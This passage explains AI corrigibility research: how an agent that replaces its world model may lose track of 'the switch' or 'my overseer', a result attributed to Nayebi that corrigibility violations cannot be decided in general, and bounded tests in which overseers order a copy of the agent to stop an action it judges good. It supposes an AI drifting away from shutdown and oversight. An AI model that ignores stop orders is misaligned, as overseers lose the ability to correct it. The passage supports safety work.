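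A fixed definition can also become outdated. If the agent replaces its old model with one that uses different concepts, "the switch" or "my overseer" may no longer refer to the right thing. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate the rules of corrigibility, but checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. Overseers can therefore test each new model in a copy of the agent before the agent itself uses it. One such test is to order the copy to stop an action it is sure is good.
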